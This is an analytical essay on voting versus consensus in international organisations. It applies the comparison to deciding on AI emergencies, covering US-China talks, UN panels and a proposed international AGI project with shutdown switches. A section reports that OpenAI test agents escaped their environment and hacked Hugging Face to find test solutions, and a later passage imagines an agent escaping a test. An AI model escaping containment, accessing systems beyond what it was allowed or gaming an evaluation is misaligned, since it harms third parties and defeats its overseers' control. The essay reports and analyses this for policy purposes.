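The members of two conservation treaties vote often, even though they have many of the same reasons not to. One of the treaties is CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species. Delegates discussed 50 proposals to change its lists of regulated species when they met in Samarkand in late 2025. They held 46 rounds of voting and adopted 353 decisions, according to IISD's *CITES marks 50th anniversary, grants protection to 77 new species*.

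Their rules also favour consensus. SPREP, an environmental organisation of Pacific island states, summarises them as requiring decisions on resolutions and other documents by consensus as far as possible, and otherwise by two-thirds. Under Article XV of CITES (1973), changes to the main lists need two-thirds of the votes cast and take effect 90 days after the meeting for every party that has not made a reservation. Other parties then treat a party with a reservation as a non-member for trade in that species, according to CITES's *Resolution Conf. 4.25 (Rev. CoP14)*. A reservation therefore exempts a government from a listing without exempting its trading partners, so an exporter still has to find a buyer.

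The right to opt out helps explain why CITES members vote so readily, as it does at ICAO. It cannot be the whole explanation, because MARPOL also has an opt-out and IMO members still twice avoided deciding on the emissions rules. CITES proposals are also smaller and easier to separate. A government that loses a vote on a shark may win one on a lizard the same afternoon, and its defeat does not undo a wider bargain.

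Voting there does not replace negotiation. One dispute in Samarkand concerned the criteria for listing a species because it looks like a protected one. Britain and the EU tried to reach a compromise overnight and failed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that delegates then spent some time arguing about how to vote. One version failed by 63 votes to 59, short of the 82 votes it needed, and delegates then rejected the other.

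A defeat was not always final, either. A committee rejected a proposal to list guggul, a shrub whose resin is used in incense and traditional medicine, because of concerns about enforcement. The sponsors learned from that vote how much they needed to change, and Pakistan brought the full conference a version that exempted finished products ready for sale. Members adopted it by secret ballot, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports.

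Sometimes a vote is just a quick way to reject a proposal. Members used a secret ballot to reject proposals by southern African countries to reopen limited trade in ivory and rhino horn, according to Down To Earth's *CITES CoP20*. A proposal by the EU, Honduras and Panama to list all eels of the genus *Anguilla* lost by 100 votes to 35, as the campaign group Robin des Bois reported in *Eight pieces of good news and two pieces of bad news* (2025). The eel proposal would also have failed under a consensus rule, but its sponsors could have prolonged the discussion, leaving less time for the rest of a 114-item agenda that had to be covered in two weeks.

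The International Whaling Commission shows what can happen when the losing side never expects to win. Changing its catch rules takes three-quarters of the votes cast, and a government that objects in time is not bound by the change. In 1982 members voted to suspend commercial whaling. Norway objected and still hunts whales commercially. Japan also objected but later withdrew its objection, and for three decades it caught whales under scientific research permits.

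In September 2018 members voted down a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan left the Commission at the end of June 2019 and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters the next day. The threat of this kind of defection is supposed to make majorities hold back, but here it did not. Many governments on the winning side object to commercial whaling in principle, so Japan could not easily offer them anything in return for a quota. They may have preferred losing Japan as a member to accepting one.

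Japan's departure was only a partial loss for the majority, because Japan also ended its hunt in the Antarctic. But the Commission can no longer set rules for Japanese whaling, and Japan no longer has a vote there. For decades, the right to object to decisions had let members vote without losing Japan, although Japan had given up that right on the decision it disliked most.

### How the explanations fit together

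The wish to avoid defeat explains who asks for consensus, while the other explanations mostly address why a majority might agree to it. More than one explanation often applies to the same case. The ozone bargains combined a package deal with a minority that could protect itself. In the IMF, legitimacy matters more because the largest shareholders can usually win a vote on a loan. At the WTO, members fear both that they will lose some future vote and that a member with a large market will refuse to cooperate.

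Secrecy seems to matter most in the Council of the EU, where votes on laws are public and ministers have to defend their votes at home. ICAO members do vote on technical standards, and majorities at the IAEA and the OPCW do make accusations, so none of these explanations is needed in those cases.

Better evidence could separate some of these explanations. To test the legitimacy explanation, researchers could check whether countries that had no rule on ractopamine before 2012 adopted the Codex limits less often than similar limits passed by consensus. This would exclude the EU and others that had already decided. Researchers could also use CITES, which tells parties when they may enter reservations and reports on them afterwards. If narrow margins weaken a rule, close votes should lead to more reservations than lopsided ones, even after adjusting for the larger number of opponents. Secret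 ballots make this adjustment difficult because nobody knows who the opponents were.

Researchers could test the secrecy explanation by studying an organisation that switched between roll calls and secret ballots while its members and subjects stayed much the same. They could test the self-protection explanation by following one government across several organisations and recording whether it asked for a vote or for consensus, and whether it expected to win.

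The existing datasets can help with only part of this. Gould's records which organisations have consensus rules, which Blake and Payton's does not do explicitly. *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, by Sommerer and Tallberg, counts the yearly decisions of 20 organisations from 1980 to 2015. Combining Gould's data with these counts might show whether organisations with consensus rules make fewer decisions, but not why their members chose those rules.

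Accounts of what changed delegates' minds are the most useful records for understanding their motives. One Codex chair described a long dispute over two options. He announced that he would send the matter to the Executive Committee if members could not agree, and the committee might have chosen something worse than either option. Several delegations worked out a compromise during a break, and the full meeting accepted it. The meeting's report would show only a consensus, but the chair's account shows that members reached it only under the threat that somebody else would decide.

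## Would a majority power speed up AI decisions in a crisis?

No international body appears to have the power to halt work on the most capable AI models if the developer's host country objects. EU ministers can pass AI laws by qualified majority, but the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, are not EU members. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member and could in theory treat an AI incident as a threat to peace. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, as Forethought notes, but either the United States or China can veto it. A majority power over AI would therefore need a new treaty.

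### What governments had set up by late 2026

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited the United States that month, he and Donald Trump agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round would be on 27 November.

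US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Ten days before the November round, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

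A voting rule would add nothing to a channel between two governments, because neither can outvote the other. The UN's work on AI includes many more countries but does not bind them. Its scientific panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel warned that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Its first thematic report, on AI systems that act on their own, urges governments not to wait for scientific certainty (TecnoAndroid, *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*). New co-chairs are preparing a second Global Dialogue (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

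The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, up from close to 50 a year earlier (*A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). They spoke before a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held on 23 November, where the organisers did not plan to negotiate formal rules. At the summit, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to set up a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

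The UN's experience with autonomous weapons suggests that this timetable is ambitious. According to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, UN discussions of these weapons began in 2013, and efforts to negotiate a binding treaty recently suffered a setback.

### Forethought's proposal and the Intelsat rule

Most proposals for an international AI project do not go into this much detail. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) does, though the research group presents it as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. It proposes that a group of countries jointly build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

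The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are essential to making advanced chips. China could join later. Votes would follow ownership shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent together.

| Decision | Approval needed | Could the United States approve it alone? | Could the others approve it without the United States? |
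|---|---|---|---|
| Most decisions | More than half of the votes | Yes | No |
| Major decisions, such as a model's basic goals, its deployment or the release of its weights | Two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders | No | No |
| Decrypting the weights | Six of the nine founders | No | Yes |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. Under the last rule, six other founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, but releasing them would still be a major decision.

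If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over the two-thirds that a major decision needs. If one founder with 1 per cent voted no, the United States would need support from outside the founding group. Four founders could also block a major decision, however few votes they held.

The United States would have a veto over every vote and could settle most matters by itself. Forethought wants the other countries to have real influence over only a few decisions, because this makes the plan more acceptable to Washington and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy. In a crisis, the United States could then act quickly for all the members. But if it wanted to continue and every other member wanted to stop, it would win the vote.

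Forethought proposes a technical safeguard against that danger. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of all the founding countries would have switches that shut the centres down. If each leader could use the switches alone, any one of the nine governments could stop the project quickly and without a vote, even if it was mistaken or hostile. If all nine had to act together, the American president could keep the project running by refusing.

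The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the global satellite communications network. Member states' voting rights were based on their use of the system. Under Intelsat's first agreements, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so some European countries had to agree. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, so the United States no longer needed European support, according to Forethought's review of voting rules.

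This rule gave the Europeans time to ask for changes but no permanent veto. It also gave the United States a reason to wait out the 60 days instead of making concessions. An AI body could use the same idea with a much shorter period. For example, an emergency order could need two-thirds of the votes for the first six hours and a simple majority after that. A minority could then delay the order for at most six hours, which might still be enough time for a government to point out that the alarm was false.

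### Six stages of a response

Governments usually have to go through six stages before they can stop an AI system from causing harm, although some may overlap:

- **Detection:** someone notices that something is wrong.
- **Attribution:** investigators work out which system is responsible and who runs it.
- **Notification:** those who know tell the governments that need to act.
- **Convening:** the governments assemble people with authority to decide.
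- **Bargaining:** they agree on a response, or one side outvotes the other.
- **Implementation:** someone shuts down the system, changes the passwords or repairs the damage.

A majority vote can directly shorten only the bargaining between governments, so the share of time it saves depends on how long the other stages take. Suppose a government learns of an attack twelve weeks after it happened, and a group of governments then needs a week to agree on what to do. If a vote cuts that week to a day, the total time from attack to decision falls from 91 days to 85, or by about 7 per cent. If the government had learned of the attack after one day, the same vote would cut the total from eight days to two, or by 75 per cent.

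The speed of bargaining can also vary under the same decision rule. In *Time to React* (2014), Heidi Hardt compared how quickly four regional organisations responded to crises: the African Union, the European Union, the Organization of American States and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Drawing on interviews with ambassadors, she argues that personal relationships and informal contacts help explain why some responded faster. An ambassador who knows a colleague well can find out over the phone what the colleague's government would accept.

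Hardt studied responses such as peace operations, which take much longer to organise than shutting down a computer system. Still, her finding is a reason for the United States and China to staff their channel with people who deal with one another regularly before an emergency.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks without a person directing each step, and OpenAI had disabled some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following dates.

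| Date | Event | Days from the start of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet in other work; around this time an OpenAI team notices some unauthorised access | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff advise that the test need not stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline | 6 before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through another flaw | 3 before |
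| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 0 to 2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party | 5 after |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment | 9 after |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 14 after |

Press reports support the main dates. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms that OpenAI publicly named its models as the source of the breach five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI waited roughly ten days before telling Hugging Face.

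Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of OpenAI's response after 13 July therefore relies more on the company's own statements.

Identifying the attacker took longest. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew then that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server.

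Each company had part of the evidence, so exchanging technical details faster might have saved several days. If Hugging Face had been able to send the server address to every large AI developer on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised it that day instead of on the 20th. An international body could run such an exchange without the power to outvote its members.

Suppose a body could also have ordered a halt by majority vote, and OpenAI had notified it on 20 July. If it had matched the IAEA's Board, which in September 2026 acted eight days after a report, it would have voted on 28 July, three days after OpenAI stopped the model. If it had moved as fast as the IMF's board did over Mexico, it could have voted on 21 July and ordered the halt four days before OpenAI completed it. Even then the gain would have been small, because OpenAI had already blocked the test and restricted the agents' internet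 access on 20 July.

Such a body could have prevented the attack only by acting on the earlier warnings. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, but the people who saw it did not think they had to stop the test, and the company's incident-response leaders did not yet understand how the agents were communicating. A vote on 28 June might have prevented the attack, but no government had any reason to call one.

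OpenAI's experience also shows how hard a halt can be to carry out. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model's family, but then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI wanted to stop the model and had access to all its own records. Foreign inspectors would find it much harder to check a developer that did not want to stop.

### When a breach crosses a border

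Hugging Face and OpenAI could investigate together once they realised they were looking at the same incident. Cooperation may be harder when the victim is a foreign government. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

A government in that position first needs to know which files the agent opened, whether it copied them and whether the developer still has them. Most of the answers are in the developer's records. A majority of governments could demand those records in an afternoon, but only the developer, or a court or regulator in its home country, could produce them. A voting rule also would not help a government that has not yet learned of the breach. For this kind of incident, a duty to notify the victim within a day would probably save more time than any change in how governments vote.

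### The case for a majority power

In the next crisis, governments may know what is happening but be unable to agree on what to do. A consensus rule is then more likely to fail as membership grows. Suppose each government has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to an emergency measure, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody objects is about 67 per cent in a group of 20, but about 2 per cent in a group of 193. The real odds are better because governments influence one another, but persuading the last few takes time that members may not have.

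A majority power could also speed up bargaining without being used, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle early. Majority rule has sped up the passage of ordinary EU laws, but it may not have the same effect in an emergency.

This argument is stronger when governments disagree about the evidence. If the UN's scientific panel is right, governments will have to act before the evidence is clear, and under consensus the most sceptical government can make all the others wait. Suppose two-thirds of the members think that an AI system is copying itself onto other computers and the rest suspect ordinary software faults. A vote lets the group act on its best guess. That guess will sometimes be wrong, so a majority power is safer for measures that members can reverse, such as a three-day pause, than for permanent ones.

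A majority could take many useful measures without the outvoted minority's cooperation. It could publish the technical signs of an attack, send its own experts to help the victims, pay for repairs or name the company responsible. Members could also block connections from the system within their own countries. An AI body could investigate incidents much as the OPCW does, at least where the victims opened their systems to it.

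In some cases a majority could also put pressure on the host. Forethought's plan includes countries that supply essential chips and chipmaking equipment among the founders, and suggests they could threaten to withhold supplies from the United States to get it to join. The same threat might help enforce a later decision, but it would work too slowly to end an emergency, because a developer could keep running the chips it already had.

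Built-in controls would make decisions faster. If a model could run only with keys from six countries, a government that lost a vote could not run it alone. This would remove much of the fear of defection that discourages majorities from forcing votes elsewhere. But governments would have to accept the controls before the crisis, when the country with the most advanced AI has the least reason to do so.

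### The case against

A halt to training is very different from an investigation. A halt works only if the few countries that host frontier developers enforce it. If 150 governments voted for one and the United States and China voted against, the largest training runs would continue. The United States and China could each order a halt at home without an international vote if they both wanted one.

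A majority power would therefore matter most in a narrow set of cases. In one, a host government is undecided, and a large majority abroad makes it easier to overrule a company at home. In another, the host governments agree but need help from many other countries, for example to find copies of a stolen model, and a few of those countries refuse.

An outvoted host would also be under strong pressure to defect. Forethought argues that countries close to AGI would see a risk of "total disempowerment" if others got there first. A government that believed this would lose far more by stopping than France or Germany loses when outvoted on an EU law. It might also expect to need the other members much less once it had built AGI, so the threat of losing their cooperation would deter it less. Belief in this risk would therefore make an emergency vote seem urgent, but would also make its result harder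 to enforce.

But a government may also fear losing control of the AI itself. It would then have less to lose by stopping than if it feared only falling behind other countries, and it might accept a halt if its rivals stopped too. It would need proof that they had stopped, which a vote cannot provide. Inspections and a way to monitor large data centres would do more to bring about such an agreement than a rule for outvoting one of the parties.

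A majority power might even slow down the earlier stages. Suppose a company tells its government that an agent has escaped from a test. If passing the report on could lead to a binding order to stop work on the country's best model, officials have a reason to keep investigating until they are certain, or to decide that the incident was not serious enough to report. Saving two days of bargaining would help little if the report arrived two weeks late.

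Finally, the United States may refuse to join a body in which other countries could outvote it, as Trump's statement in Shenzhen suggests. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official quoted by VOA, thinks September's limited agreement may already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. Forethought's proposal avoids this problem by giving the United States 52 per cent of the votes, but the majority power could then bind every country except the one with the strongest AI industry.

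### Other ways to decide quickly

Governments could shorten other stages, or do some of the bargaining before an emergency begins.

| Arrangement | What it speeds up | What could still cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| An official with delegated powers | Convening and bargaining | The official hesitates, or a host refuses to obey |
| A silence procedure | Convening | One government objects |
| An agreed trigger | Notification and bargaining | Governments dispute whether the incident meets it |
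| A double majority of hosts and other states | Bargaining among the other states | The hosts disagree |

Global health law already delegates some emergency decisions to an official. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international health emergency after consulting an expert committee, without a vote by member states. The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, which do not bind governments.

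An AI body could go further and let its director order a 72-hour pause. The pause would end early if a majority of members voted against it, and extending it would take a new decision. Members would still bargain, but the system would be off while they did, so a government could no longer keep it running by prolonging the talks. The short limit would also reduce the harm from a mistaken pause. Host governments would have to require in advance that their developers obey the director, which is a large concession but perhaps easier to accept for three days than for an unlimited period.

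A little evidence favours strong officials. In a survey that Forethought summarises, staff at international organisations thought that organisations with independent secretariats solved problems better and that organisations with consensus rules solved them less well. The survey measured opinions rather than results and was not specifically about emergencies.

A silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline, is easier for governments to accept than a majority power because each government keeps its veto. The IMF and ICAO have used versions of it with deadlines of about six days. An AI body could set the deadline at twelve hours and save the time needed to arrange a meeting.

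But on a contested measure, one government would probably object, leaving the members without a decision. They could instead require three objections to block a measure, as IRENA's Assembly does, but then no government could veto it alone. A short deadline also makes silence harder to interpret. A government that has not objected by morning may agree with the proposal, or its only AI specialist may not have read it yet.

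With an agreed trigger, governments decide in advance which events require which response. The health regulations are again a model, since they require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. For AI, the hard part is choosing the threshold, and experts who spoke to VOA about the US-China channel differed on it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

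The choice of threshold would have mattered in 2026. The July attack on Hugging Face clearly met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, because it did not cause enough harm. Triolo's might even have required a warning in May, when OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed access keys to create a page on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July attack, but a report about it could have led someone to look more closely at the test environment. However, a low threshold would also produce many reports of minor incidents, which officials might start to ignore.

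Triolo adds that both governments would first need laws requiring their companies to report serious incidents. Without such laws, a government might never learn of an incident and so could not warn the other. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, the September agreement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

A double majority would deal directly with the problem of the hosts. Suppose a body has 22 members, two of which host frontier developers, and an emergency halt needs a majority of the hosts, which here means both, and a majority of the 20 other states. If both hosts agreed, the halt could pass even with nine of the other states voting no. The hosts would still need at least 11 votes from the other states to pass any measure, and the rule would prevent those states from ordering a halt that neither host would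 enforce.

Under this rule the United States and China would each have a veto, so it would not save time when they disagreed, but it would when they agreed and a few other governments were holding out for concessions. As more countries hosted frontier developers, the rule would become more like a true majority power. With five hosts, for example, three could outvote the other two. Those two would then have to decide whether to shut down their own developers' models, and the body would need a way to check any shutdown.
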